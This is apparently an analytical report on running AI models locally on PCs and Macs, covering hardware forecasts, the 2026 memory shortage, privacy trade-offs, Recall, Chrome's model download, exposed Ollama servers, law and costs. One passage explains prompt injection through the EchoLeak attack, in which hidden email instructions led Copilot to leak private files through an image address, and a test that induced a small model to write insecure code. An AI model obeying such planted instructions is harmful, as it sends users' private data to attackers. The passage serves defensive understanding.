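Local AI features are not yet standard on Windows. On an ordinary PC, summarising text in Notepad or removing an object from a photo uses a server, and Copilot in Word and Outlook uses one on every PC. The exception for people without a subscription is Notepad on a Copilot+ PC, which can run its AI features locally, though this option began in English only, according to Engadget's *Notepad's AI writing features will soon run locally on Copilot+ PCs*. Copilot+ PCs also have local search and, in preview, local dictation that corrects the text as the user speaks.

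A recent Mac comes closer. Dictation is local, and so is some of the rewriting and summarising, without a subscription or a change of settings. It still fails a strict version of the test, because the user can't assume that a given summary stayed on the machine. The advantage also depends on people using Apple's own programs. Someone who writes in Word and pays for Copilot is in the same position on a Mac as on Windows.

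Hardware is probably no longer the main obstacle on Windows. Edge can run Aion Instruct on a computer without a separate graphics card, and an ordinary desktop processor has enough memory bandwidth to run a model of that size at a comfortable speed. Yet the Windows version of the same model will at first need a Copilot+ PC or a supported graphics card. If Microsoft let Notepad use the CPU version, summarising and rewriting there could run locally for many people after a single update. The answers would be slower and the battery would drain faster, and Microsoft may also want to keep a reason for people to buy Copilot+ PCs.

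Even where the Presence claim holds, it is weak evidence of use. Edge and Windows download their models on request, so a computer can qualify even if its owner has never used a feature that needs one. Chrome's 4 GB file shows only that the browser judged the computer fast enough, and the user may never have benefited from it. In these announcements, Microsoft, Apple and Google describe the features and hardware in detail but don't report how many people use the local models or what share of requests the models handle.

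The limited evidence on users' reactions is mixed at best. Microsoft withdrew Edge's AI search of the browsing history in June 2026 after complaints (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft just pulled the plug on Edge's creepy AI history search*). By October it was testing a switch to turn off on-device AI in Edge, but it was unclear which features the switch controls (Vivek, 2026, *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI*).

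## Which computers can run these models

The Presence claim concerns the computers people already own, and many are old. In November 2025 Jeffrey Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, put the installed base of Windows PCs at around 1.5 billion, according to heise's *Windows 10*. He said about 500 million of them could run Windows 11 but hadn't moved to it, and another 500 million that were four years old couldn't run it. Clarke was speaking from memory on a call with investors, so these are round numbers.

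Each year, manufacturers ship less than a fifth as many PCs as are in use. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026), who track PC sales for the research firm IDC, counted 284.7 million shipments in 2025, including Macs, and 263.3 million in 2024. At the 2025 rate, a feature built into every new PC from tomorrow would take a little over two and a half years to reach half of all PCs.

The oldest PCs may also be the last to be replaced. Clarke saw their owners as customers waiting to buy, but a year later HP's chief financial officer, Karen Parkhill, told investors that the upgrades prompted by Windows 11 were mostly over and that the little remaining demand came from smaller businesses and consumers (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*). If she is right, many people with old PCs will keep them until they break.

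### NPUs and memory

Market researchers count "AI PCs", which usually means computers with an NPU. Gartner (2025) expected manufacturers to ship 77.8 million of them in 2025, or 31% of the market. TechRadar's *Your next device will be an AI PC* (2026) reports that Intel forecast about 130 million out of 260 million for 2026. At HP the share reached nearly 60% in the three months to October 2026, above the company's 50% target.

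These shares overstate how many new PCs can run the model built into Windows. A Copilot+ PC needs at least 16 GB of memory and an NPU rated at 40 TOPS or more, while Intel's first laptop chips with an NPU reached only about 11 TOPS. A laptop with a fast NPU but 8 GB of memory doesn't qualify either. A five-year-old desktop with 32 GB of memory and no NPU can hold a larger model than most Copilot+ PCs, though Windows may not include a model for it.

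The table extends the earlier laptop calculation to larger machines, still at 4 bits. It reserves half the memory for the operating system and other programs on machines with up to 32 GB, and 16 GB on the 64 GB and 128 GB machines. It allows between 0.5 GB and 7 GB for the cache.

| Memory | Largest model | A model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | Just under 3 billion parameters | Aion Instruct |
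| 16 GB | About 9 billion | Qwen3-8B |
| 32 GB | About 24 billion | GPT-OSS-20B |
| 32 GB on a graphics card | About 40 billion | Muse Glimmer 30B |
| 64 GB | About 70 billion | Llama 3.3 70B |
| 128 GB | About 190 billion | GPT-OSS-120B |

Built-in models fit in 8 GB of memory, though tightly. Having 16 GB matters more for Displacement, because Qwen3-8B, which won or tied on about half of real chat prompts, needs that much.

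### The memory shortage of 2026

PC makers have had trouble getting memory this year, largely because the companies that run cloud AI models are in effect outbidding them for it. Memory is also the part that limits local models. A server that runs a large model has to hold the model's weights in memory, along with a cache for every user it is serving. Laptops and servers both use DRAM, the standard type of working memory, and the same few companies make most of it. Ong and Gornicki (2026), also at IDC, describe memory makers moving production away from consumer electronics to supply data centres. AI customers have already secured roughly half of the available production capacity, according to IDC estimates in TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

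TechSpot reports that DRAM prices rose by an average of 47% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and prices for NAND flash, the chips used for storage, by 63%. Gartner (2026) expected in February that memory would peak at 23% of the cost of a PC's parts. At HP, memory and storage together went from 15–18% of that cost to nearly 40% within a year.

PC sales fell sharply in the third quarter of 2026. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) counted 62.7 million PCs, down 20.1% on a year earlier, and Omdia (2026) counted 58.1 million, down 21.2%. Part of the drop came because manufacturers and shops had stocked up earlier in the year to get ahead of price rises. But Kang's *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (2026) forecasts a larger fall of 27% for the fourth quarter.

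IDC lowered its PC forecasts during 2026. In February, IDC (2026) expected the PC market to fall 11.3% in 2026, stay flat in 2027 and rebound in 2028. By December it expected falls of 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million PCs, followed by growth of only 4% in 2028. Memory makers are due to add capacity in 2028, with some relief expected in the second half, but TechSpot notes that much of the new supply should go to AI and server customers first. The expected date of relief has slipped before, so late 2028 may be optimistic too.

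IDC also expects the shortage to noticeably reduce the baseline amount of memory in PCs, according to iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. HP is turning to cheaper designs and different component configurations before it raises prices. Ehsan (2026) points out in *HP Earnings* that putting less memory in a PC helps HP's margins but works against its plan to sell machines for local AI.

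Laptops with 8 GB of memory are therefore staying on sale, and one of them, Apple's MacBook Neo, is selling well. The Neo launched at $599 and helped Apple's US shipments grow 32.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to I-Connect007. It has the same processor as the iPhone 16 Pro, which failed on most queries in the Saad-Falcon tests when running a 4-billion-parameter model. The Neo can run Apple's built-in model, so it counts towards Presence, but it is a poor substitute for a cloud assistant.

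Gartner expects PCs under $500 to disappear by 2028. This would raise the share of new PCs that can run a model, but people who would have bought the cheap ones would keep their current PCs. Gartner expects businesses to keep PCs 15% longer and consumers 20% longer by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Entry-level PC market to ‘disappear’ by 2028*.

### When half of all PCs could run a built-in model

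These figures allow a rough estimate of when the Presence claim will come true. Suppose the installed base stays at 1.5 billion, so the claim needs 750 million qualifying computers. To begin with, count Macs with Apple's own chips and Windows PCs with any NPU. Gartner's 78 million AI PCs for 2025, plus an assumed 40 million from 2024 and 60 million older Macs, make about 180 million at the end of 2025. Suppose too that all of these stay in use, and that each new qualifying PC replaces one that doesn't qualify. Then

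*qualifying PCs at year end = qualifying PCs at year start + sales × share of new PCs that qualify*

Without a shortage, PC sales might have stayed at 285 million a year. In August 2025 Gartner expected AI PCs to make up 55% of sales in 2026, and shares of 70% in 2027 and 85% in 2028 could plausibly follow. At those shares, sales would add 157 million AI PCs in 2026, 200 million in 2027 and 242 million in 2028, and the total would pass 750 million around November 2028.

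The next table is based on IDC's December sales forecasts up to 2028 and an assumed 240 million PCs a year after that. In the faster case, half of new PCs qualify in 2026, as Intel forecast. In the slower case, the share reaches 50% in 2028, as Gartner now expects. The other shares are assumptions, and the totals are in millions.

| Year | Sales | Share (faster) | Total (faster) | Share (slower) | Total (slower) |
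|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 255 | 50% | 308 | 40% | 282 |
| 2027 | 227 | 60% | 444 | 45% | 384 |
| 2028 | 236 | 70% | 609 | 50% | 502 |
| 2029 | 240 | 80% | 801 | 60% | 646 |
| 2030 | 240 | 90% | Past half | 70% | 814 |

The total passes 750 million around September 2029 in the faster case and August 2030 in the slower one, so the shortage delays this by between ten months and nearly two years. Lower sales alone would account for only about five months of the delay. The rest comes from the smaller share of new PCs that qualify, which forecasters disagree about most. HP's experience supports the faster case, but HP may be ahead of the market because its business customers have been buying premium machines.

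Windows can also run its model on some graphics cards. Nvidia said in January 2024 that it had shipped more than 100 million of its RTX graphics processors. Some of those are no longer in use and some are in PCs that already have an NPU, but newer cards and AMD's cards add to the number. If 120 million PCs qualify only because of their graphics cards, the date moves to about February 2029 in the faster case and November 2029 in the slower one.

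Several of the simplifications make these dates too early. Clarke's figure covers only Windows PCs, and adding 100 million Macs to the base would delay the result by about three months. If none of the Windows AI PCs sold before 2026 has a fast enough NPU, the delay grows by about four months. Some PCs bought in 2024 will also wear out before 2030. But the dates could also be too late, because the installed base may shrink. To keep 1.5 billion PCs in use with sales of 227 million a year, people would have to keep each one for 6.6 years on average, up from 5.3 at the 2025 rate. If they get rid of some without replacing them, reaching half of the base will take fewer PCs.

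Counting browsers makes a much bigger difference. A model that the browser downloads on request is enough for Presence. Edge, which comes with Windows, now offers one even on some computers with no separate graphics card. By Clarke's figures, about a billion PCs can run Windows 11. If three-quarters of them can run the model in Edge, half of the installed base already qualifies.

Probably fewer than three in four PCs can run these models today, because many are short of free disk space or have 8 GB of memory that other programs mostly fill. That share depends less on sales of new PCs than on how far Microsoft and Google lower their requirements, which they can do with a software update. But half of all PCs are unlikely to have a model built into the operating system before 2029 unless Microsoft brings the CPU version of Aion Instruct to Windows itself.

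### Machines with up to 128 GB

A small part of the market is moving the other way, towards more memory. Laptops built on Nvidia's RTX Spark chip have up to 128 GB, shared by the processor and the graphics hardware. The graphics processor in an ordinary gaming PC runs models at full speed only if they fit in the card's own memory, and even the RTX 5090 has 32 GB.

This much memory is expensive. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for developers with 128 GB of shared memory, cost $3,999 when it went on sale in October 2025. Earlier that year, Framework, a maker of repairable computers, announced a desktop with an AMD chip and the same amount of memory for $1,999. Both prices predate the steepest rises in the cost of memory.

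A computer with enough memory for a large model may still run it slowly. The DGX Spark reads 273 GB a second from memory. A dense model of 190 billion parameters takes up about 103 GB and reads all of it for each token, so it could write fewer than three tokens a second. GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 5 billion active parameters, reads less than 3 GB per token, which limits it to roughly 100 tokens a second. The machines with the most memory are therefore best suited to mixture-of-experts models.

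Businesses are likely to be the main buyers of these computers. In HP's latest quarter, shipments of business PCs fell 28% but revenue from them rose 23%, so revenue per PC rose about 70%. Revenue per consumer PC rose about 35%, as shipments fell 31% and revenue fell 7%. Some of these increases pass on higher memory prices, but Ehsan attributes the growth in business revenue to customers choosing premium machines. Desktops, the easiest PCs to fit with a large graphics card, made up only a fifth of shipments in the third quarter, according to Omdia figures in Telecompaper's *Global PC shipments slump 21% in Q3* (2026).

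## What local processing keeps private and what it does not

Summarizing text on the user's own computer keeps the text off a company's servers. How much this protects the user depends on what risks the text would face on a server and how many of them also exist on a laptop.

### Where a cloud request is exposed

| Where the text is exposed | Who could read it | If the model runs locally |
|---|---|---|
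| On the network | Anyone watching the connection | No request travels |
| In the provider's logs | The provider | The provider has no copy |
| In human review | Staff and contractors | Staff see only what the user sends in as feedback |
| In training data | Possibly later users of the model | The company has no text to train on |
| In a lawsuit | Lawyers, courts, police | The provider has nothing to hand over, but the user may |
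| In a breach | Criminals | Criminals have to attack the user's computer instead |
| In a sale of the company | The new owner | The company has no chats to sell |

Encryption hides the words of a request on the network, but not the size and timing of the data packets. Cloud assistants send their answers a few words at a time, so the packet sizes give clues to the words. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or showed that software could use these patterns to pick out chats about one topic, the legality of money laundering, from thousands of others. For many of the assistants they tested, every chat the software flagged was on that topic, although it missed at least half of the chats that were. OpenAI, Microsoft and some other providers have since disguised the packet sizes.

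Courts can override a provider's promise to delete chats. OpenAI normally erases a chat from its servers within 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025, the New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted chats as evidence, so Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered it to keep those it would otherwise have erased. The order covered free users and most individual subscribers, who had no part in the case, and applied to new chats until late September. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026. A company can't hand over a chat it never received. A court can still order users to produce their own files, including a chat history on a laptop, but the users would know about it.

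Some companies also have people read or listen to users' requests. In 2019 the Guardian reported that contractors checking the accuracy of Apple's assistant, Siri, regularly heard medical conversations and other private moments, often because Siri had started recording by accident. Apple apologised and made the review optional. Two years later it moved Siri's speech recognition onto iPhones with recent chips, so the audio no longer had to leave the phone. Safety is another reason for review. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that its staff read chats in which someone appears to be planning to harm others, and that they may contact the police.

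Companies differ in whether they train on chats. Since 2025, Anthropic has trained on consumers' Claude conversations unless they opt out, and it keeps those conversations for up to five years. Google says that by default it can also use consumers' data from Chrome's generative AI features to improve its models, but not data from schools or from companies that manage the browser through its cloud service.

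It is unclear how much training on private chats harms any one user. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on requests to ChatGPT and got it to reproduce more than 10,000 passages from its training data, some with people's contact details. Those passages came from the public web, so the experiment is evidence that models can repeat their training data, not that private chats have leaked this way.

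In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held over a million lines of logs, including users' chats. Browser add-ons that connect a web page to a cloud assistant create further copies of users' data. *Big Help or Big Brother?*, a UC Davis study by Vekaria and his team, found that these add-ons often share personal information with their own servers and with outside trackers such as Google Analytics.

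A provider can also go out of business, and users cannot know in advance who will then own their conversations. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and those conversations were among the assets for sale. Forty-two state attorneys general objected, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that user data will move with the platform, except the data of users under 18.

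Local processing improves privacy, mostly because it avoids putting many people's text in one place. A database of millions of chats attracts more criminals, litigants and buyers than one person's laptop does. But large providers employ security teams, which most laptop owners don't have.

### What can still leave the computer

A program that runs its model locally may still send its maker data about how people use it, called telemetry. Chrome, for instance, counts how often web pages call each function of its built-in language model, according to *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), the notice in which Google's team proposed opening the model to all websites. Counting calls doesn't require the text the model processes, and the counts reveal much less than a log of chats would, though a program could collect more.

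A silent switch to a server is a bigger problem. *Prompt API*, a page on the web developer reference site MDN, suggests that a website can turn to a cloud service when the browser has no suitable model. Bogadi's notice also encourages developers to write substitutes for browsers without one, and lists cloud services among the options. The same button on a website could then process text locally in Chrome but send it to a cloud service in another browser. Microsoft's sample program for Windows also sends text to the cloud on computers without a local model. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, also offers models on its own servers. Their names end in "-cloud", which is easy to overlook for people who installed the program to avoid the cloud.

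Web search also sends text off the computer. A local model's training data ends at a fixed date, so many programs let the model search the web for newer information, and the search company receives each query. A user who asks whether a clause in a confidential contract is unusual may not expect the model to search for the clause's exact wording, which could include the client's name.

An attacker can exploit the same connections by hiding instructions in a document, for example in white letters on a white page. This attack, known as prompt injection, works because a language model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are commands. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to collect private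 data from the user's files and put it into the address of an image. The user's program would then fetch the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and found no sign that anyone had used it.

Running the model locally wouldn't have prevented EchoLeak, which affected a cloud assistant. The programmer Simon Willison argues that the danger comes from combining private data, text from strangers and some way of sending data out. A local summariser with no network access can't send data out, so the worst a hidden instruction can do is spoil the summary. A local agent that can browse and send email has all three. Small models may also be easier to fool. In 2025, the software company Quesma tested GPT-OSS-20B as a programming assistant and got it to write code with deliberate security holes in up to 95% of attempts, while larger cloud models resisted better.

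The program also leaves a record on the disk. Ollama's command-line version, for example, saves the prompts people type. Cloud assistants can have the same weakness. In 2024 the developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito found that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations in plain text where any other program could read them, and OpenAI then encrypted the files. Malware that steals passwords can usually copy chat histories too, as can a partner who knows the PIN or an employer who administers the laptop. A backup service may also upload the folder that contains them.

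### Windows Recall

Microsoft's Recall shows how much alarm a feature can cause even if its data never leaves the computer. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that Recall would save a screenshot every few seconds and use local models to read the screenshots, so that users could search for anything they had seen. Microsoft presented local storage and processing as the main protection.

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont tried an early version of Microsoft's Recall and found the text it had extracted from screenshots in an ordinary database file. Windows encrypts the disk, but that mainly protects the data while the computer is off or before the owner signs in. After that, the owner's programs can read the files, and so can malware. Beaumont estimated that several days of someone's text took up about 90 kilobytes, small enough to steal in a moment. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published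 TotalRecall, a free tool that copied the database and the screenshots. James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero then found a way for a program to read the data without administrator rights.

Recall created a new record of everything on the screen and left it where common malware could take it, though the researchers found no leak to Microsoft. Local processing made this possible, because few people would have let Microsoft upload a picture of their screen every few seconds, and processing the pictures on its servers would have been expensive. A promise that data stays on the device can lead a company to collect far more of it.

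Microsoft postponed Recall in June 2024 and that September published a new design, which made Recall optional and let users remove it. Recall now encrypts the pictures and the database, and the computer's security chip protects the keys. Windows decrypts the data only after the user confirms their identity with Windows Hello (face or fingerprint recognition, with a PIN as a fallback), and only inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even an administrator's programs can't read. A filter that is on by default is meant to leave out passwords, card numbers and identity numbers.

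Later tests found the filter unreliable. When Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tested a preview in December 2024, Recall left out the payment pages of two online shops but saved a card number he had typed into Notepad and another on a web page he had built. He tested the released version for The Register in August 2025 and still found gaps that depended on the words near the number. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began using a Windows setting meant for copy-protected films to keep its chats out of Recall, because Microsoft gave app developers no better way to opt out. Signal's developers were also thinking of the other people in a conversation, since someone who sends a message set to disappear can't know whether the recipient's computer has kept a picture of it.

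The new encryption has held up better than the filter. In April 2026 Hagenah published a new version of his tool that waits until the user unlocks Recall, then takes the data from the less protected program that displays it, without trying to break into the enclave. Microsoft replied that this crosses no security boundary, since the user has already given access. That is technically defensible, but most malware operates in the same situation. The protection is still a great improvement on the earlier database, which any program could read at any time, because the attack is now harder and has to happen while Recall is open.

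### Chrome's download without a prompt

Recall's critics objected to what the feature recorded, whereas Chrome's critics in 2026 objected to the mere presence of a model on their computers. The fullest evidence is in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a That Privacy Guy post by the privacy consultant Alexander Hanff.

On 23 April 2026 Hanff created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated audit of 100 websites. A program loaded each page and waited five minutes, and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. The next afternoon Chrome created a folder for the model and finished putting the 4 GB file into it 14 and a half minutes later. Hanff took these times from the log of file changes that macOS keeps, which Chrome can't alter. Chrome's own files matched the log and showed that Chrome had measured the Mac's graphics memory to see whether the computer qualified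 for the model. This is strong evidence for one computer, and Google hasn't disputed the basic point.

In contrast, Google's developer documentation, *The Prompt API* (2025), says that the model downloads the first time a website uses it, and tells developers to check for a user's click first. No one clicked anything in Hanff's profile. Both accounts can be correct if Chrome also downloads the model in the background for its own features. Hanff found a setting in Chrome's files whose name refers to such a download. Users who read only the developer documentation would have had no reason to expect it.

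Hanff argues that the download broke European law, though this is one consultant's opinion and not a regulator's ruling. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind cookie banners, forbids companies to store information on someone's device without consent unless it is strictly necessary for a service the person has explicitly requested. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal, so Google can't rely on the model file containing nothing about the user. Google could reply that the model is part of the browser, which the user chose to install, and that people expect a browser to warn them about scams. That reply seems weaker for 4 GB of data that also serves writing features the user may never open. Hanff also makes arguments under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which applies only to personal data. He points to Chrome's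 measurements of the hardware, but that case is harder to make.

Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* reports Google's response that the model powers scam detection and developer tools without sending data to the cloud. According to Gouin-Peyrot (2026), in *Google révèle discrètement la vérité sur les téléchargements de l'IA embarquée*, Google added four sections to its help page between 29 July and 1 August, on which devices qualify, when downloads happen, computers with several users, and company settings. Google began introducing the "On-device AI" switch in February, before the complaints, but some users still didn't have it in May, as Android Authority reported.

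Turning off Chrome's "On-device AI" switch removes the local model, but Thurrott notes that the AI features that don't use that model may keep running. Someone who uses the switch to protect their privacy may lose the private features and keep the ones that send text to Google.

The argument intensified when Google edited the text beside the switch. In Chrome 147, the text said that the models ran on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Chrome 148 omitted those words. heise online's *Chrome* confirmed the change on one of its own Macs but did not establish why Google made it. That Privacy Guy offered three explanations: the promise had been false, it was about to become false, or Google's lawyers no longer wanted to defend it. A more mundane possibility is that the old wording would have promised too much once Chrome 148 opened the model to all websites, including Google's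 own. Those sites can send a visitor's text to Google even if Chrome doesn't and the model still runs locally.

### Websites that run the model

TrendAI found that any secure (HTTPS) site can run the model without asking permission. It also reports that Chrome doesn't show when this happens or limit how often.

The developer documentation mostly supports this but adds some conditions. According to MDN, a page can start a session with the model only if the user has recently interacted with the page, though this requirement doesn't apply to each request within the session. Google's documentation adds that an advertisement or other frame from a different site can't use the model unless the main page grants it access. Neither mentions a permission prompt like the ones browsers show for the camera or microphone. So a page can't run the model the moment it loads, but a click on its cookie banner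 would probably be enough.

The risk to the user's text is small, since no part of the documented interface lets a page read other tabs or files. But a page can use the visitor's processor and battery for its own purposes, and it can learn about the computer by checking whether the model is available before starting a session. The result depends on hardware, because Google requires either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or at least 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores. The result can therefore become part of a fingerprint, a set of technical details that together identify a computer without cookies.

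DataDome's *How Chrome's New AI Web APIs Are Enabling Hardware Fingerprinting* explains how a site could compare Chrome's answer about its AI model with the memory and processor the browser reports. DataDome sells bot-detection software and sees this as a way to catch programs that lie about their hardware, but the same check works on people. Hanff (2026) posted in October that around 30% of 100 leading English-language sites were using Chrome's AI interface for fingerprinting, for Google advertising or for both. This figure needs checking, because the post included no list of sites or method, and a page may also ask about the model simply to decide whether to show a summary button.

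Chrome could have asked for permission. In October 2026 Opera previewed a similar feature that lets users decide site by site (Vargas, 2026, *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop*), and the browser downloads a model only if the user agrees (Levytam, 2026, *Opera Brings On-Device AI to Websites and Extensions on Mac*). Companies that manage Chrome for their staff also have finer control than people at home. Bogadi lists one policy that stops the model from downloading and another that blocks websites while leaving Chrome's own AI features working.

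### Model servers open to the internet

People who run their own models can expose them by mistake. Like Llama on Windows, Ollama runs a small server for other programs. By default it accepts requests only from the same computer. Users who want to reach it from a phone or another room often change that setting, and if the router or firewall lets outside traffic through, anyone on the internet can use the server, because Ollama doesn't require a password.

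In September 2025, Cisco's security group Talos looked for such servers with Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, and found about 1,100, about a fifth of which had models ready to use. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported in January 2026 that they had seen about 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. The counts differ mostly because Talos took a quick snapshot through one search engine. The larger figure probably counts some home computers more than once, because their internet addresses change. About 23,000 hosts were persistently online and accounted for most of the activity, so that is a better estimate of how many stay exposed.

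Strangers can run their own requests on a computer with an open server, but this doesn't automatically reveal the owner's past chats, because Ollama's server doesn't store them. Nearly half of the hosts in the larger scan had models that could call tools, which may give outsiders a way into other systems. Software flaws make this worse. In 2024 Wiz described one, since fixed, that let anyone who could reach an Ollama server take control of it. These servers belong mostly to enthusiasts, companies and researchers. Users of Notepad or Apple Mail aren't exposed in this way, which is an argument for built-in models over ones that people set up themselves.

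### What the law gains and still requires

Wherever the model runs, the GDPR applies to a company summarising customers' complaints but not to someone summarising their own letters at home. If the company uses a cloud assistant, Article 28 requires a contract that binds the provider to follow the company's instructions. If the provider's servers are outside Europe, the company also needs a legal basis for sending the data there. A local model that sends nothing out avoids both requirements because its maker never handles the data.

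Most of the company's other duties remain. It still needs a lawful reason to process the complaints, and it has to tell customers about the processing, protect the data and report serious breaches. Local processing can make some duties harder to fulfil. When a customer asks for a copy of their data, or for its deletion, the company has to look for summaries too, and these may be on 500 laptops instead of one server. The company may also have no log of which employees used the model and what they used it on.

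In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It also concluded that companies using someone else's model should check whether its developer trained it lawfully. Both conclusions apply whether the model runs on a laptop or in a data centre.

Local processing helps more with health and professional secrecy rules, because they often depend on whether anyone else received the information. In the United States, a cloud company that handles patient records for a hospital is a "business associate" under the health privacy law HIPAA and has to sign a contract, even if the records are encrypted and it has no key. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers doesn't need such a contract for the model. It still has to assess risks, control who can open records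 and secure its laptops. Encryption is important because losing a properly encrypted laptop usually doesn't count as a breach that the hospital has to report.

German doctors and lawyers can go to prison for revealing a client's secrets. Since 2017 the law has let them use outside service providers where necessary, as long as they bind those providers to secrecy. A model that runs on their own computer involves no such provider. American lawyers have a similar reason to prefer a local model. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that they need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its users, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.

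Running a model locally doesn't make documents legally privileged, though. In February 2026 the New York judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that legal privilege didn't cover documents that a defendant had prepared with Claude. One of his reasons was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats, so the defendant couldn't expect them to stay confidential. A local model would have removed that objection, but he also reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer, which is equally true of a local model.

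### How to test a feature that claims to be local

No single test settles the matter, but a user can do most of these without special software.

1. Find the documentation for the particular feature, not the product. Phrases such as "on device or in the cloud" or "may use" mean that the program can choose.
2. Disconnect from the internet, restart the program and try the feature on new text. If it fails, it probably needs a server. If it works, it can run locally but may not always do so.
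3. Reconnect and watch the processor, graphics and NPU graphs in Windows' Task Manager, or the processor and graphics graphs in Activity Monitor on a Mac. A local model keeps at least one of them busy while it writes. If nothing moves, the work is happening elsewhere.
4. Check how much data the program sends, using Resource Monitor on Windows or the Network tab of Activity Monitor. This works well for dictation and pictures, which are large. A 3,000-word contract is only about 18 kilobytes and can easily disappear among a program's other traffic.
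5. Block the program's internet access in a firewall and keep using the feature. If it works as before, leave the block in place. Some features run in a separate part of the system, so this isn't conclusive either.
6. In Chrome, open the internal page called on-device-internals, which shows whether the model is installed, as Voss describes. This establishes only that Chrome has a model, not that a given button uses it.
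7. Type an unusual phrase, close the program and search its data folder for the phrase. If it turns up, look for a setting that deletes the history, and check whether a backup service copies the folder.
8. For Ollama or a similar server, make sure that it accepts connections only from the same computer (the address 127.0.0.1), and that web search and models with "-cloud" in their names are off.
9. Repeat the tests after a major update, because a company can move a feature between the computer and a server without changing the button.

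## Cost, private servers and mixed systems

Companies had practical reasons for putting AI assistants on servers, and some would still apply even if a laptop could run the best model. Apple and Google have also begun to build servers meant to be nearly as private as the user's own computer, which weakens the privacy argument for local models.

### Why assistants run on servers

Greater capability is still a good reason to run long jobs on a server. Small models do well on tasks that take one step, but an agent that has to get fifty steps right needs a lower error rate than small models have reached. A server doesn't guarantee a strong model, though. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested the model on Apple's private servers with MMLU exam questions between December 2025 and March 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 17 to 23%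 higher on a public leaderboard. Apple has since announced new server models.

Batching, which means processing many users' requests at once on one chip, gives providers a stronger reason. A laptop running Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits reads 4 GB of weights to produce each token for its one user. A server can read the same 4 GB once and produce a token for each of, say, 64 users, though it must also read each user's separate key-value cache. With 1,000 tokens of context per user, the data read per token falls from about 4.1 GB to 0.2 GB, a factor of 21. With the 4,000-token contract from the first section, the larger caches cut the factor to about eight. Batching matters most to whoever pays for the chip, and a laptop's owner has already bought a processor that sits idle most of the day.

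The need for up-to-date information is a weaker reason to run the model on a server. An assistant needs a web index to answer a question about today's news, and no laptop can hold one, but the model that reads the search results can still run locally. Similarly, using one assistant on several devices requires syncing the chat history, but a company can store that history without running the model in the same place. A server does help people whose phone or cheap laptop is too weak to run a decent model.

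Revenue gives the provider, but not the customer, a reason to run the model on a server. A company with a server can charge a monthly fee, set usage limits and cut off people who don't pay, all of which are harder when the model is a file on the customer's disk. It can also keep its best weights secret. Apple has less need of these advantages because it sells the computer, and a good local model makes the computer more attractive.

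### One user's costs

Consider someone who makes 20 requests a day, each with 1,500 tokens of input (the question and any pasted text) and 500 tokens of output. That comes to 40,000 tokens, or about 30,000 words, a day. The table gives the cost of a year of this use at assumed prices:

- A subscription costs $20 a month.
- An open-weight model on someone else's server costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.
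- Electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.
- The local model has 8 billion parameters. It reads 600 tokens a second, writes 25, and draws an extra 40 watts while it works.
- Enough memory for the local model adds $300 to the price of a laptop that lasts five years.

| Option | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Subscription to a cloud assistant | $240.00 |
| Hosted open-weight model, paid per token | $3.83 |
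| Local model on a laptop that already has the memory | $0.37 |
| Local model, including the extra memory | $60.37 |

Electricity adds little to the cost because the laptop runs the model for only seven and a half minutes a day. Nearly all of the cost is memory, which this year's shortage has made more expensive. To recover the $60 a year through savings on hosted-model charges, the user would need to process about 700,000 tokens a day, which would take the laptop a little over two hours. The hosted model would still be cheaper if the assumed prices were wrong by a lot. At five times the token price, it would cost $19 a year.

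Someone whose laptop already has enough memory can therefore run a local model almost for free, but few people would save money by buying a better computer to do so. A larger machine compares even less well with a subscription. Nvidia's DGX Spark, at its launch price of $3,999, costs about $800 a year over five years, more than three subscriptions.

The subscription is expensive for what this user does with it, but it also buys frontier models, web search and apps for every device. Its main competitor may be the free version of the same assistant. For a heavy user, an agent that processed 5 million tokens a day would cost about $480 a year on the hosted model, but the laptop would need more than 15 hours a day to do the same work.

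### The software maker's costs

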